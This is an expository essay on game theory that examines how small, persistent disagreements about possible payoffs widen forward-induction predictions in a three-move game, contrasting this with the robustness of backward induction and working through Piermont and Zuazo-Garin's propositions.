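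Only player 2 has a standard subjective model. Player 1 fully understands the disagreement, but player 2 doesn't suspect it, and nothing player 1 does can reveal it to her. As n grows, the two values approach 2 from opposite sides. Since 2 is also the most that player 1 can get by advancing, the players disagree about whether advancing could ever make sense, and forward induction is sensitive to that disagreement.

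### What players know about their own payoff types

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin impose one consistency condition on the lists. If player 1 considers certain payoff types possible for player 2, player 1 must also think that player 2 considers exactly those types possible for herself. In their words, it is common knowledge that "players know their own set of payoff types".

Their formula for this condition is stricter than the words. For each payoff type of player 2, collect the utility functions of both players in every state that player 2 could consider with that type. This gives one set per payoff type, and C₂ is the collection of these sets. The formula requires

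C₂(the state space player 1 considers) = C₂(the state space she thinks player 2 considers).

In the leading example, player 2 has only one payoff type, so each side of the formula contains a single set. For n = 10, the left set contains the payoffs with x = 1.9 and the right set contains those with x = 2.1. The two sides differ, so the formula, read literally, excludes the example.

It would exclude much more than that. Merging the sets for all of player 2's payoff types gives every combination of utilities in the state space. If C₂ is the same on both sides, player 1 must therefore think that player 2 considers exactly the same payoffs possible as player 1 does. The condition also applies to every later step in the list, so players could disagree about the possible payoffs only if no player ever suspected a disagreement.

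Piermont and Zuazo-Garin clearly intend the weaker condition that they state in words. The example satisfies it, because player 2 has no private information in either state space and her own payoffs are the same in both. The condition is better read as being about private information. Players then agree on what player 2 might privately know, but may disagree about any other part of the payoff state, including parts that affect her own payoffs. Repairing the formula by comparing only player 2's own utilities would also admit the example, but it would exclude the naval battle if Yi knew that the Japanese had overlooked the current, since they were wrong about their own payoff from attacking.

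### When two models are close

We need a distance between state spaces to say that a disagreement is small. The names of the states are arbitrary, so Piermont and Zuazo-Garin replace each state with the utilities it assigns to the outcomes and compare the resulting sets. In the three-move game, each state becomes a point with eight coordinates. If only x varies, a single number is enough to describe each state.

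They measure the distance between sets by the Hausdorff distance. For two finite sets A and B, it is the smallest number r such that every member of A lies within r of some member of B, and every member of B lies within r of some member of A. In symbols,

H(A, B) = max { max over a in A of (min over b in B of |a − b|), max over b in B of (min over a in A of |a − b|) }.

The distance between {2} and {1.9, 2.1} is 0.1. The distance between {2} and {2, 5} is 3, because 5 is 3 away from 2, the only member of the other set.

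This calculation does not use probabilities. Suppose one player considers only x = 2 possible, while another also considers x = 5 possible but gives it a probability of one in a million. Their initial beliefs are almost the same, but their state spaces are 3 apart. Initial beliefs can therefore converge along a sequence of models even if the state spaces do not.

The comparison also takes account of who knows what. Suppose that x is either 2 or 3. If player 1 knows which, she has two payoff types, one that considers only {2} and one that considers only {3}. If she doesn't know, she has a single payoff type, which considers {2, 3}. The same payoffs are possible in both cases, but player 1 considers different sets of payoffs once she knows her type. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin therefore apply the Hausdorff distance a second time, to the collections {{2}, {3}} and {{2, 3}}. Both {2} and {3} are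 at distance 1 from {2, 3}, so the distance between the two cases is 1.

A sequence of whole lists, or subjective payoff structures, converges to a benchmark if the first entries converge to the benchmark's first entry, the second entries to its second entry, and so on. For any finite number of levels, structures far enough along the sequence nearly match the benchmark at those levels, but their entries at higher levels can be anything that satisfies the condition on payoff types.

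This leaves considerable freedom. Suppose that the first 99 entries in player 1's list are {2} and all later ones are {100}, then postpone the change to level 200, level 300, and so on. The lists converge to common knowledge of x = 2, although each contains infinitely many entries equal to {100}. (The change always comes at an even level, which describes a view held by player 2. If it came at an odd level, player 2 would think that player 1 is wrong about her own payoff type.) Piermont and Zuazo-Garin later use this freedom to introduce state spaces at high levels in which any strategy could be dominant.

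In the leading example, the state spaces are close at all levels at once. For n = 10, every state space in the table is 0.1 away from {2}, and for n = 1000 the distance is 0.001 at every level. In the email game, and in the lists that end in {100}, closeness holds only up to some finite order. One could reasonably object that this is too weak a sense of "close", but the objection does not apply to the leading example.

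Two subjective models are close only if their payoff types and belief hierarchies are also close. This follows automatically in the leading example, where each player is certain of a value of x that approaches 2, so her hierarchy approaches common belief in x = 2.

### Belief restrictions that everyone knows

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin regard the belief restrictions that Battigalli and Siniscalchi introduced in 2003 as the closest earlier approach. These restrictions, written Δ, specify which conjectures each payoff type of each player may hold. Everyone knows Δ, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Interactive epistemology in simple dynamic games*, Battigalli and Tebaldi (2019) call such restrictions transparent and study a version of strong rationalizability in which every conjecture must satisfy them.

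Some assumptions can be expressed in either framework. If everyone knows that player 2 gives x = 2 probability 1 at every history, one can write this as a restriction on her conjectures or as a state space containing only x = 2. But Δ can also restrict beliefs about behaviour, for instance by requiring player 2 to give D2 a probability of at least one half after A1, and it can set limits on probabilities, for instance by requiring her always to give x = 2 at least 0.9. A state space cannot do either, because it only determines which payoffs may have positive probability.

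However, Δ cannot express the leading example. Player 2 is certain throughout that x = 2 + 1/n and thinks that player 1 is too, while player 1 is certain of a different value. If the restriction on player 1's beliefs were common knowledge, player 2 would know that player 1 disagrees with her. Subjective payoff structures cannot impose restrictions on behaviour, but they can describe such mistakes about what others consider possible.

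In both frameworks, the fixed restrictions take priority over the belief that other players are rational. If player 2 sees a move that would not be sensible in any state she considers possible, she has to conclude that player 1 is not rational, rather than that her own state space is too small. A different model could let a player drop a restriction when it prevents her from explaining a move as rational. Small errors in the restrictions might then have different effects, so the results on subjective payoff structures depend partly on giving the restrictions priority.

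### Unawareness as a source of lasting disagreement

A player in this model never questions her state space, however strangely her opponent behaves. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's main justification is that she may be unaware of some possibilities. The payoff state can stand for physical circumstances that affect what the outcomes are worth, such as the current in the strait. Someone who has never thought of such a circumstance generally won't discover it by watching her opponent, because she can't infer from his moves what she has overlooked.

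This interpretation also limits the lists. If player 1 is aware that player 2 is aware of some state, then player 1 must be aware of that state herself, so the state space she attributes to player 2 must be contained in her own. The leading example violates this limit, because player 1 considers only x = 1.9 but attributes x = 2.1 to player 2. She has evidently thought of x = 2.1 and ruled it out, which is ordinary disagreement.

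The example fits with a small change. If player 1's state space contains both values and x is her payoff type, she knows from the start that x is 1.9, while player 2 is unaware of that value. Player 1 still knows her own payoff and what player 2 thinks, so the same choices are best for her. The state space {1.9, 2.1} is still only 0.1 away from {2}. The example therefore doesn't depend on the feature that conflicts with unawareness.

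If the limit applies at every level, the players are naively unaware: they never suspect that others are considering something they themselves have missed. Without the limit, the framework can also represent introspective unawareness, in which a player suspects that she is overlooking something but can't say what.

Most game theorists who study unawareness have looked at players who are unaware of actions or strategies, not payoffs, and they usually let awareness grow during the game. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* has an example with two players, Rowena and Colin, who will choose actions at the same time. Colin is aware of the actions B and S but not of a third, M. Before they choose, Rowena decides whether to tell him about M. If she does, he chooses it. If she doesn't, he thinks B and S are the only actions either of them has, and he chooses B. Rowena does best by keeping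 quiet and choosing M herself.

Colin's view of the game thus depends on Rowena's first move, whereas Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's players keep the same state space throughout. A fixed state space is more plausible for hidden circumstances than for actions. Anyone who sees an opponent take an unforeseen action learns that the action exists, but the Japanese learned nothing about the current by watching Yi take up his position. The assumption is less suitable for negotiations, for example, where one side can point out a risk that the other had missed.

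Overconfidence can have similar effects. In *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, Murooka and Yamamoto (2021) study people who act repeatedly and learn about an unknown state from public signals, but interpret the signals with a wrong model. In one example, a worker overestimates his own ability and his colleague doesn't notice. The colleague is right about the worker's ability but wrong about how the worker sees it, which is an error at the second level. The players in the paper update their beliefs by the usual rules of probability, as in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's framework, but they learn from public signals instead of trying to explain each other's surprising moves.

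### Later versions of the framework

Wang also separates what players can revise from what they can't, but assumes that what they can't revise is common knowledge. An "information structure" lists the possible states and what each player knows about them throughout the game. This knowledge is always correct. A separate "type space" describes initial beliefs, which players may abandon after a surprise. The framework therefore allows small changes to initial beliefs, but not the disagreement about which states are possible that occurs in the leading example.

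The 2021 paper defines a subjective payoff structure and a belief hierarchy separately. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's 2026 revision, listed as submitted on Zuazo-Garin's website, seems to combine them. According to Wang, the revision's type space describes persistent beliefs as well as initial ones. Wang also reports that the payoff states in its largest type space include every way of assigning utilities to outcomes. The 2021 paper starts from the same set of utility functions, but each player can rule out almost all of them, and the paper's leading example relies on this.

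## How a small disagreement widens forward-induction predictions

With n = 10 in the leading example, player 1 gets 1.9 from stopping at once, but player 2 believes it is common knowledge that player 1 gets 2.1. Player 1 knows that player 2 believes this. They agree about the other payoffs: (0, 0) after d, (2, −1) after D2 and (1, 1) after A2. If it were common knowledge that player 1 gets x = 2 from stopping at once, forward and backward induction would both predict that player 1 does so. With the disagreement, backward induction still predicts this, but the forward-induction prediction changes.

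### Solving the game with the disagreement

Player 2 reasons about an imagined player 1 who gets 2.1 from stopping. The real player 1 has different payoffs but has to predict player 2's reply, which depends on what the imagined player 1 would do. We therefore have to keep track of three sets of strategies.

Under forward induction, the imagined player 1 stops at once whatever she expects, because stopping pays her at least 2.1 in every state player 2 considers possible, and advancing pays at most 2. Round 1 therefore removes both of her plans that begin with A1. If player 2 nevertheless sees A1, no surviving plan is consistent with it, so forward induction puts no limit on what she expects next. As before, advancing is a best choice for player 2 exactly when she thinks A2 at least as likely as D2. Both of her replies survive this round and every later one, since the imagined player 1 never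 regains a plan that begins with A1.

The real player 1 gets 1.9 from stopping and will choose D2 if she reaches her last move. If she gives the reply a probability p, advancing pays her 2p on average, which is at least 1.9 when p is at least 0.95. For general n, the condition is

2p ≥ 2 − 1/n, or p ≥ 1 − 1/(2n).

Both of player 2's replies survive, so player 1 may hold any belief p between 0 and 1. She can therefore stop or advance, and if she advances, player 2 may reply with d or a.

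As in the benchmark, backward induction requires best choices at every history, so player 2 must expect sensible play after A1 even if she cannot explain A1. The imagined player 1 also prefers D2 to A2, so player 2 expects D2 and replies d. The real player 1 foresees this and stops, because stopping gives 1.9 and continuing would give 0. The table shows what is left after each round.

| After round | Forward: imagined player 1 (x = 2.1) | Forward: player 2 | Forward: real player 1 (x = 1.9) | Backward: imagined player 1 | Backward: player 2 | Backward: real player 1 |
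|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | a; d | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | D1 then D2 | a; d | D1 then D2; A1 then D2 |
| 2 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | a; d | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | D1 then D2 | d | D1 then D2; A1 then D2 |
| 3 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | a; d | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | D1 then D2 | d | D1 then D2 |

Further rounds change nothing. Forward induction allows three outcomes: D1, (A1, d) and (A1, a, D2). Backward induction allows only D1. (In a few places, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin write A1 for A2 or D1 for D2 when they describe this solution, but the payoffs make clear which moves they mean.)

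Two familiar properties of forward induction fail here. When payoffs are commonly known, every forward-induction outcome is also a backward-induction outcome. That isn't true in this game, so a player or analyst who tries to explain every move as rational ends up with more strategic uncertainty than one who doesn't. Forward induction also loses its robustness. The calculation is the same for every n, so the plan "A1, then D2" survives whether the players disagree by a tenth or a millionth, but it disappears at x = 2, which violates upper hemicontinuity.

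The wider prediction doesn't depend on exact numbers. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin point out that, for any given n, all three outcomes remain possible in every model close enough to the one with the disagreement. For n = 10, they remain possible if every payoff at the first three levels of each player's list stays within 0.05 of its original value. The real player 1 then still gets less from stopping than from reaching D2, and the imagined player 1 still gets more.

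### Why a small change has a large effect

At x = 2, player 2 can explain A1 only by supposing that player 1 is certain of the reply a, expects 2 from either opening move, and happens to choose A1. If x rises by even a tiny amount, this explanation fails and player 2 can no longer explain A1. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe this as an ordinary feature of best choices. A choice that is only tied for best can stop being best after the slightest change in payoffs.

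This matters because forward induction restricts player 2's beliefs only at histories that some surviving strategy reaches, so she doesn't have to expect sensible play after a move she can't explain. Suppose that, for every n, she responds to A1 by giving A2 a probability of 0.75. Each of these beliefs is allowed, because no condition applies after A1, and their limit also gives A2 a probability of 0.75. At x = 2, however, player 2 can explain A1 again and must give D2 probability 1. The sequence of allowed beliefs therefore converges to a belief that is not allowed, and the reply a, which those beliefs justified, is no longer justified.

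Backward induction avoids this because it imposes the same kind of condition after every history, whether or not player 2 can explain how the game got there. It rules out a probability of 0.75 for A2 at x = 2 as well as for each n. Schipper and Zhou suggest that "continuation-game rationalizability" might have been a better name for backward rationalizability, since the reasoning applies to every continuation of the game.

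Player 2 believes that player 1 gives up at least 0.1 by advancing. Choosing A2 at the last move would lower player 1's payoff by a further 1. It seems odd to conclude from a sacrifice of 0.1 that someone might well make one ten times as large, but strong rationalizability ignores the size of a mistake. If we relaxed it to let player 2 accept explanations in which player 1 gives up as much as 0.2, she could explain A1 at x = 2.1 as a small sacrifice by someone who still plans to choose D2, and she would reply d.

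That repairs the leading example, but the same problem returns at x = 2.2. If player 2 takes x = 2.21 to be common knowledge, she can't explain A1, because it gives player 1 at least 0.21 less than stopping. Yet a player 1 who gets 2.19 from stopping and tolerates the same losses can choose A1 if certain that player 2 will reply a. Any fixed limit on acceptable losses creates a new borderline case. The repair may still be worthwhile in practice if exact ties are more common than payoffs that differ by exactly 0.2.

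### Playing dumb

When player 1 advances in the leading example, player 2 can only regard the move as irrational, but player 1 may profit from it. If player 2 replies with a, hoping for A2, player 1 gets 2 instead of 1.9 and player 2 gets −1. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call this "playing dumb". They compare player 1, who can gain by acting less rational than she is, with people in research on strategic communication who can gain by acting as if they had less information than they do.

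Their historical example is the Roman emperor Claudius. According to Suetonius, Claudius claimed in speeches that he had feigned stupidity under Caligula because he could not have survived otherwise. Nobody believed him, and a book soon appeared arguing that no one ever pretends to be a fool.

The predictions widen only if player 1 knows about player 2's mistake. Suppose instead that player 1 takes x = 1.9 to be common knowledge, while player 2 takes x = 2.1 to be common knowledge. Player 2 could still answer A1 with a. But player 1 thinks that player 2 can explain A1 and will reply d, so she stops. Forward induction then predicts only D1, even though the players' payoffs and player 2's reasoning have not changed.

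She must also be very confident. The closer x is to 2, the less she can gain by advancing and the surer she has to be of the reply a:

| n | Payoff from stopping | Largest possible gain from advancing | Lowest probability of a at which she advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 1000 | 1.999 | 0.001 | 0.9995 |

With n = 1000, player 1 risks 1.999 to gain 0.001, so she stops if she thinks the chance that player 2 replies d is more than 1 in 2000. Player 2's belief doesn't have to be extreme for her to reply a, since she does so whenever she thinks A2 is at least as likely as D2. But forward induction only allows player 2 to hold such a belief and does not imply that she will. Rationalizability identifies what is consistent with the stated assumptions about reasoning, without assigning probabilities. An analyst who thinks player 1 has even modest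 doubts about the reply can therefore still predict D1 when n is large.

The two new outcomes also differ in how much error they require. In (A1, a, D2), player 2 is mistaken, but player 1 may be entirely right about her, including her reply. In (A1, d), player 1 was at least 95% sure of a different reply, and she gets 0 instead of 1.9. As n grows, player 1's possible gain shrinks but the losses don't. Player 2 still loses 1 in the first case, and player 1 loses almost 2 in the second.

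If the state space is common knowledge, a player cannot successfully play dumb, that is, pass for irrational or even for slightly less sophisticated than she is. Suppose player 1 has a plan that begins with A1 and is strongly rationalizable, meaning that it survives every round of elimination. Player 2 considers player 1's actual payoffs and beliefs possible, even if she initially gave them probability zero. So after seeing A1, player 2 must believe that player 1 is following a plan that survives every round.

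To see this in the example, suppose player 2's state space also includes x = 1.9. It is common knowledge that x is either 1.9 or 2.1 and that player 1 knows which, but player 2 is still initially certain that x = 2.1. Wang's framework covers this case. In round 1, "A1, then D2" survives for a player 1 with x = 1.9 but not for one with x = 2.1. When player 2 sees A1, she concludes that x = 1.9 and that D2 will follow, so she replies d. Player 1 therefore stops whatever x is. Player 2 starts with the same belief about x as in the leading example, but here she can abandon it when she sees A1.

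Agreement about payoffs would not be enough if the players disagreed about which *beliefs* are possible. We saw that if player 2 takes it for granted that player 1 always gives the reply d positive probability, she can't explain A1 at x = 2 and may reply with a. A player 1 who knows that she assumes this, but isn't bound by the assumption, can be certain that she will reply with a, and advance. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin exclude such cases by letting players consider every belief that fits the state spaces.

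The long-run counterpart of playing dumb is building a reputation. In the standard model, one long-lived player meets a series of short-lived opponents who think she may be a "commitment type", someone who always plays the same way. A strategic player can gain by imitating that type. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, supposes that the opponents are also unsure how the signals they see are generated, and are slightly and wrongly sceptical that commitment explains them. Even vanishingly small scepticism can leave a patient strategic player with no more in equilibrium than she would get if her opponents knew she was strategic. In the three-move game, by contrast, a tiny error about possible explanations creates a gain from imitation.

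### The role of the tie

The leading example changes both the value of x and the players' agreement about it. We can separate these changes by first varying only the value of x while keeping it common knowledge.

| Commonly known x | Does "A1, then D2" survive round 1? | Player 2's surviving replies | Outcome under forward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Yes, if player 1 gives a at least 0.95 | d | D1 |
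| 2 | Yes, but only as a tie | d | D1 |
| 2.1 | No | a; d | D1 |

The outcome is the same in every row, but player 2's strategies change once x passes 2, even without any disagreement. Above 2 she is free to choose a, though she never gets the chance because player 1 stops. The disagreement matters because it pairs the player 2 of the last row with the player 1 of the first row, who has a reason to advance.

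Write x₁ for the amount player 1 gets from stopping and x₂ for the amount that player 2 takes to be common knowledge, and let player 1 know x₂. If both are positive, forward induction allows player 1 to advance exactly when

x₁ ≤ 2 < x₂.

If x₂ is 2 or less, player 2 can explain A1 and replies d. If x₁ is more than 2, player 1 has no reason to advance, whatever the reply. The direction of the disagreement therefore matters. With x₁ = 2.1 and x₂ = 1.9, for example, the only outcome is D1. Even if x₁ is exactly 2, the benchmark value, and only player 2's value is slightly too high, a player 1 who is certain of the reply a can still advance.

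The condition also implies that an arbitrarily small disagreement can matter only when the benchmark is x = 2, because only then can it put the two players on opposite sides of the threshold. If the benchmark is x = 1.5, player 2 has to be wrong by more than 0.5 before she can no longer explain A1. If it is x = 2.5, player 1's payoff has to be at least 0.5 lower before she considers advancing.

A different rule for breaking ties would not remove the jump. *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (2023) considers players who break ties in favour of an opponent they regard as friendly, and notes that how one player breaks ties can change what others do. Suppose player 1 always breaks ties in player 2's favour, and both know it. At x = 2 she then chooses D1, because player 2 gets 0 from D1 and −1 from (A1, a, D2). Player 2 can no longer explain A1 even at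 x = 2 and may reply with either move, but the outcome is still D1. With x₁ = 1.9 and x₂ = 2.1, player 1 isn't indifferent when she is certain of a, so the rule doesn't apply and all three outcomes are possible again.

### Are games without ties safe?

Many theorems about backward and forward induction exclude ties. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, stated the equivalence of forward- and backward-induction outcomes for "generic" games, roughly those whose payoffs involve no exact coincidences. Aumann made a similar assumption when proving that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), excluding relevant ties is enough. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common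 certainty of payoffs*, study a related question about equilibria and also work with generic games. None of these results is about players who disagree over which payoffs are possible, and no published theorem seems to say when forward induction is safe from such disagreement. The rest of this discussion therefore relies on reasoning rather than established results.

The first case is a two-player game in which players see every move and there are no relevant ties. As in the leading example, player 2 believes that certain payoffs close to the benchmark are common knowledge. Player 1 knows that player 2 believes this, but has slightly different payoffs.

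In the game player 2 has in mind, Battigalli's theorem implies that all surviving plans lead to the same outcome, z. Against any surviving plan of player 2, the imagined player 1 can't do better than z, since otherwise a plan that did better would also survive. Any other outcome she could reach against that plan is strictly worse for her, because there are no relevant ties. A small enough disagreement doesn't reverse any strict preference, so the real player 1 also ranks those outcomes below z. She can get z for certain, so she chooses a plan that leads there, and the prediction doesn't widen.

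The argument fails when players don't see every move, because two choices can be equally good on average even if no two outcomes have the same payoff. We can construct an example by replacing player 1's option of stopping with a bet on heads or tails. She starts by choosing A1, heads or tails. After A1, the three-move game continues as usual. If she bets, player 2 sees that she has bet but not which side she chose, and then names a side too. Each cell shows player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

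| | Player 2 names heads | Player 2 names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 bets on heads** | 5, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 bets on tails** | −2, 5 | 6, 3 |

Neither player gets the same payoff from any two outcomes of the whole game. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will name tails with probability r, heads gives her 5 − 6r and tails gives her 8r − 2. Both equal 2 when r is one half, and for any other r one of them is greater than 2. Advancing gives her at most 2, so it is a best choice only if she is certain that player 2 will reply a and thinks heads and tails are equally likely. That one belief is enough for "A1, then D2" to survive round 1. Player 2 can therefore explain A1, so player 2 expects D2 and replies d, and player 1 bets.

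Now suppose player 2 thinks it is common knowledge that player 1 gets 2 − 1/n from (A1, a, D2), while player 1 actually gets 2 + 1/n and knows that player 2 is mistaken. Player 2 can no longer explain A1 and may reply with a. Player 1 may play A1 if she thinks the two sides equally likely and is nearly certain of a. Forward induction therefore now allows A1 for every n, while backward induction still excludes it because player 2 must expect D2. The jump depends on a strategy that survives only because it is exactly as good as another on average, and it can occur even when no two outcomes have equal payoffs.

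This suggests a more general test, which also covers longer chains of disagreement and games with hidden moves. Suppose that, in every round of the benchmark calculation, each surviving strategy is strictly better than every alternative for some allowed conjecture. (Strategies that differ only at histories they prevent count as one.) Each deleted strategy is strictly worse than some alternative, possibly a randomized one, under any allowed conjecture. A small enough change in payoffs then reverses none of these comparisons. If the players' state spaces are close to the benchmark at as many levels as the calculation has rounds, the calculation keeps and deletes the same strategies in each round for all of them. Disagreement at higher levels can only remove more strategies, so the forward-induction prediction may shrink but can't widen.

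The entry game with the rows T, M and B, where only backward induction lets player 1 enter, passes this test. Player 2 can explain entry by the plan to play T, which can pay one point more than staying out, so the explanation doesn't depend on a tie. In each round, every comparison has a margin of at least 1. So if every payoff in the players' state spaces is off by less than 0.5, player 2 still infers that player 1 won't play M and replies with P, and player 1 still stays out. In this game forward induction is more precise than backward induction and robust to small disagreements. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin are right that even tiny disagreements can undermine forward induction, but this doesn't happen in every game where forward induction narrows the prediction.

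### Where ties come from

Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never coincide exactly, but many payoffs in economic models result from somebody's choices. A seller making a final offer has a reason to raise the price until the buyer only just prefers to accept, and an employer may offer a worker no more than her next best job pays. Such offers leave the other side indifferent or nearly so. A small disagreement about how much the buyer values the good, or how much the worker values the other job, can then lead the two parties to disagree about whether accepting is better than refusing.

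Ties also occur when two paths lead to the same material result. Suppose player 1 receives the same painting after D1 and after (A1, a, D2). If player 2 is slightly wrong about how much player 1 likes the painting, the error changes both payoffs equally and the tie remains. Player 2 can still explain A1, so she replies d and player 1 stops. A disagreement about delay, however, can change the prediction. If player 2 takes it to be common knowledge that player 1 slightly prefers to get the painting sooner, she can't explain why player 1 would advance. A player 1 who in fact doesn't mind waiting and is certain that player 2 will reply a may then advance.

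## Which predictions survive small errors in the model

In the leading example, player 2 thinks player 1 gets x = 2.1 from stopping, so when she sees A1 she can only regard it as irrational. If x were 1.9, advancing would be a reasonable gamble for someone who expects the reply a. Most people in her position would wonder whether they had x slightly wrong, but player 2 can't because her state space contains only x = 2.1.

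To see how much depends on this, return to the two-state version of the game, in which player 2 can change her mind about x. It is common knowledge that x is either 2 − 1/n or 2 + 1/n and that player 1 knows which, while everyone's initial beliefs are the same as in the leading example. With n = 10, forward induction leaves these strategies:

| After round | Player 1 if x = 1.9 | Player 1 if x = 2.1 | Player 2 |
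|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | a; d |
| 2 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2; A1 then D2 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | d |
| 3 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | D1 then D2; D1 then A2 | d |

After A1, player 2 is convinced that x = 1.9 and that D2 will follow, so she would reply d. Player 1 therefore chooses D1. The same reasoning works for every n, so D1 is the only outcome, just as it is when everyone knows that x = 2.

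Player 2's initial belief about x makes no difference here. If she had given 1.9 a probability of 0.3, or one in a million, she would still attribute A1 to a player 1 with x = 1.9 and reply d. The wider prediction in the leading example therefore comes from her persistent belief that x can't be 1.9, not from her initial mistake about x.

Player 1 also has to know that player 2 can change her mind. Suppose player 2 takes it to be common knowledge that both values are possible, while player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2 considers only 2.1 possible. Player 2 would reply d, so player 1 can no longer gain by playing dumb, but she may still be certain that player 2 will reply a, and so advance. Forward induction then allows both D1 and (A1, d).

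### Could player 2 suspect that she has missed something?

The main defence of persistent beliefs is unawareness, which is less convincing for a bare number than for a tidal current, because anyone who can think of 2.1 can also think of 1.9. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin accept that a player can easily imagine every assignment of utilities, but they argue that she takes seriously only those that correspond to a circumstance she is aware of. For instance, player 2 may never have heard of a tax that takes 0.2 from what player 1 gets by stopping. She can imagine 1.9 without knowing of anything that would produce it, and A1 doesn't make her aware of the tax.

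Even so, a sensible person might treat an inexplicable move as a sign that she has overlooked something. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) models players with related doubts. They know that their conjectures about what others will do may be wrong, and they dislike this uncertainty, so they don't simply maximize their average payoff under one fixed conjecture. Their doubts concern other people's actions, not payoff states, but similar caution could affect player 2's choice.

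Suppose that after A1 player 2 estimates the probability of D2 at 0.25, so her expected payoff from advancing is 0.5. If she thinks her estimate could be off by as much as 0.3 and judges each reply by its worst case, advancing is worth 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.1 and she stops. (This worst-case rule is a simplified stand-in for the preferences in the 2026 model.) If her estimate had been zero, the worst case would be worth 0.4 and she would advance. Caution therefore makes a less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it favours d only because stopping gives player 2 the same payoff whatever player 1 was planning.

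She also can't predict player 1's next move from a vague suspicion. Perhaps x is lower than she thought and player 1 will play D2, or perhaps player 1 likes the outcome after A2 more than she thought and will play A2. She can choose between these explanations by comparing how wrong she would have to be about the payoffs. If x seems to be 2.1, she can explain "A1, then D2" by changing two of player 1's payoffs by 0.05 each, so that D1 and (A1, a, D2) both yield 2.05. To explain "A1, then A2", she has to change some payoff by at least 0.55. If she chooses the explanation with the smaller error, she expects D2 and replies with d.

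We could build this into the model by adding to player 2's state space every payoff state within 0.1 of those she already considers, and making the larger state space common knowledge. She could then explain A1 at x = 2.1 and would reply d. But the problem would return near x = 2.2, where adjustments of 0.1 are barely enough to explain the move, so a margin for error only shifts the borderline, as a tolerance for small losses does.

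### Errors in initial beliefs

The two-state version illustrates a general theorem. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's Proposition 2 concerns changes in a player's type while every state space in her subjective payoff structure stays the same. Write F(t) for the strongly rationalizable strategies of type t. The proposition states that

if tₘ → t and s ∈ F(tₘ) for every m, then s ∈ F(t).

Strong rationalizability is therefore robust to small errors in initial beliefs. Economists usually treat the state space as common knowledge, and so as fixed. In that setting, the theorem implies that forward-induction predictions about both outcomes and complete strategies survive these errors. The theorem also holds when players disagree about the state space, as long as the disagreement doesn't change along the sequence.

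The proof is by induction on the rounds of elimination. Before any elimination, every strategy is allowed, so there is nothing to prove. Suppose the claim holds up to round k, and let s be a strategy that survives round k + 1 for every type tₘ. For each m, some conjecture μₘ makes s a sequential best response. The set of possible conjectures is compact, so a subsequence of the μₘ converges to a conjecture μ, which leaves three things to check.

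The initial beliefs in μ must be those of t, and later beliefs must follow from earlier ones by conditional probability wherever possible. Both properties carry over to the limit.

We also need to show that s is a sequential best response to μ. For every m, s does at least as well as each alternative at every history it can reach. Average payoffs change continuously with beliefs and payoff types, so these inequalities still hold in the limit. Some strict inequalities may become ties, but s is still a best response when it ties with an alternative.

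Finally, μ must satisfy the forward-induction condition. For each earlier round j, let Rⱼ be the set of histories that some opponent type can reach with a strategy that survived round j. At every history in Rⱼ, each μₘ gives probability 1 to pairs of types and strategies that survived round j. By the assumption about earlier rounds, a limit of such pairs also survived round j, so μ gives them probability 1 too. Hence s survives round k + 1 for t.

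This last step works because Rⱼ is the same set for every m. It depends on which opponent types the player considers possible, not on how likely she initially thinks they are. In the two-state game, A1 belongs to R₁ because a player 1 with x = 1.9 could sensibly advance, even if player 2 initially assigns that value probability zero.

### Errors in the state space

Rⱼ can change when the state spaces change. In the leading example, A1 belongs to R₁ at x = 2 but not for any n, so the forward-induction condition applies at A1 only in the benchmark, and the last step of the proof fails.

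The first round can go wrong in only this direction. Best choices carry over to the limit, so if a sensible player can reach a history in models arbitrarily close to the benchmark, she can also reach it in the benchmark. The limit can add histories to R₁ but can't remove any. Every added history brings another restriction on beliefs, and that restriction may eliminate a strategy which every nearby model allows. Compare three sequences:

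| What changes along the sequence | Can player 2 explain A1 in the nearby models? | Can she explain it in the limit? | Her replies nearby | Her replies in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initial probability of 1.9, when 1.9 and 2.1 are known to be possible | Yes | Yes | d | d |
| The two values 2 − 1/n and 2 + 1/n, both known to be possible | Yes | Yes, by a tie | d | d |
| The single value 2 + 1/n that she considers possible | No | Yes, by a tie | a; d | d |

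Proposition 2 covers only the first row. In the second row the state space changes, but the lower value always provides an explanation, so there is no discontinuity. The third row describes player 2 in the leading example. It would look the same if x = 2 + 1/n were common knowledge, although the outcome would then be D1 throughout. Agreement on the state space therefore isn't enough to make the forward-induction *strategies* robust to small errors in that space.

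Backward induction has no such problem. Let M be a player's subjective model and B(M) her backward-rationalizable strategies. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's Proposition 3 states that

if Mₘ → M and s ∈ B(Mₘ) for every m, then s ∈ B(M).

The proof again takes a limit of a sequence of conjectures that justify s. Because the state spaces now change along the sequence, the proof must first show that the limiting conjecture fits the benchmark's state spaces. It does, because the state spaces converge to the benchmark's in the Hausdorff distance. For example, if player 2 is certain of x = 2 + 1/n in the nth model, then in the limit she is certain of x = 2, the benchmark's value. The inequalities for best choices carry over to the limit as before. Requiring best choices at every history only adds inequalities of the same form, so they carry over too.

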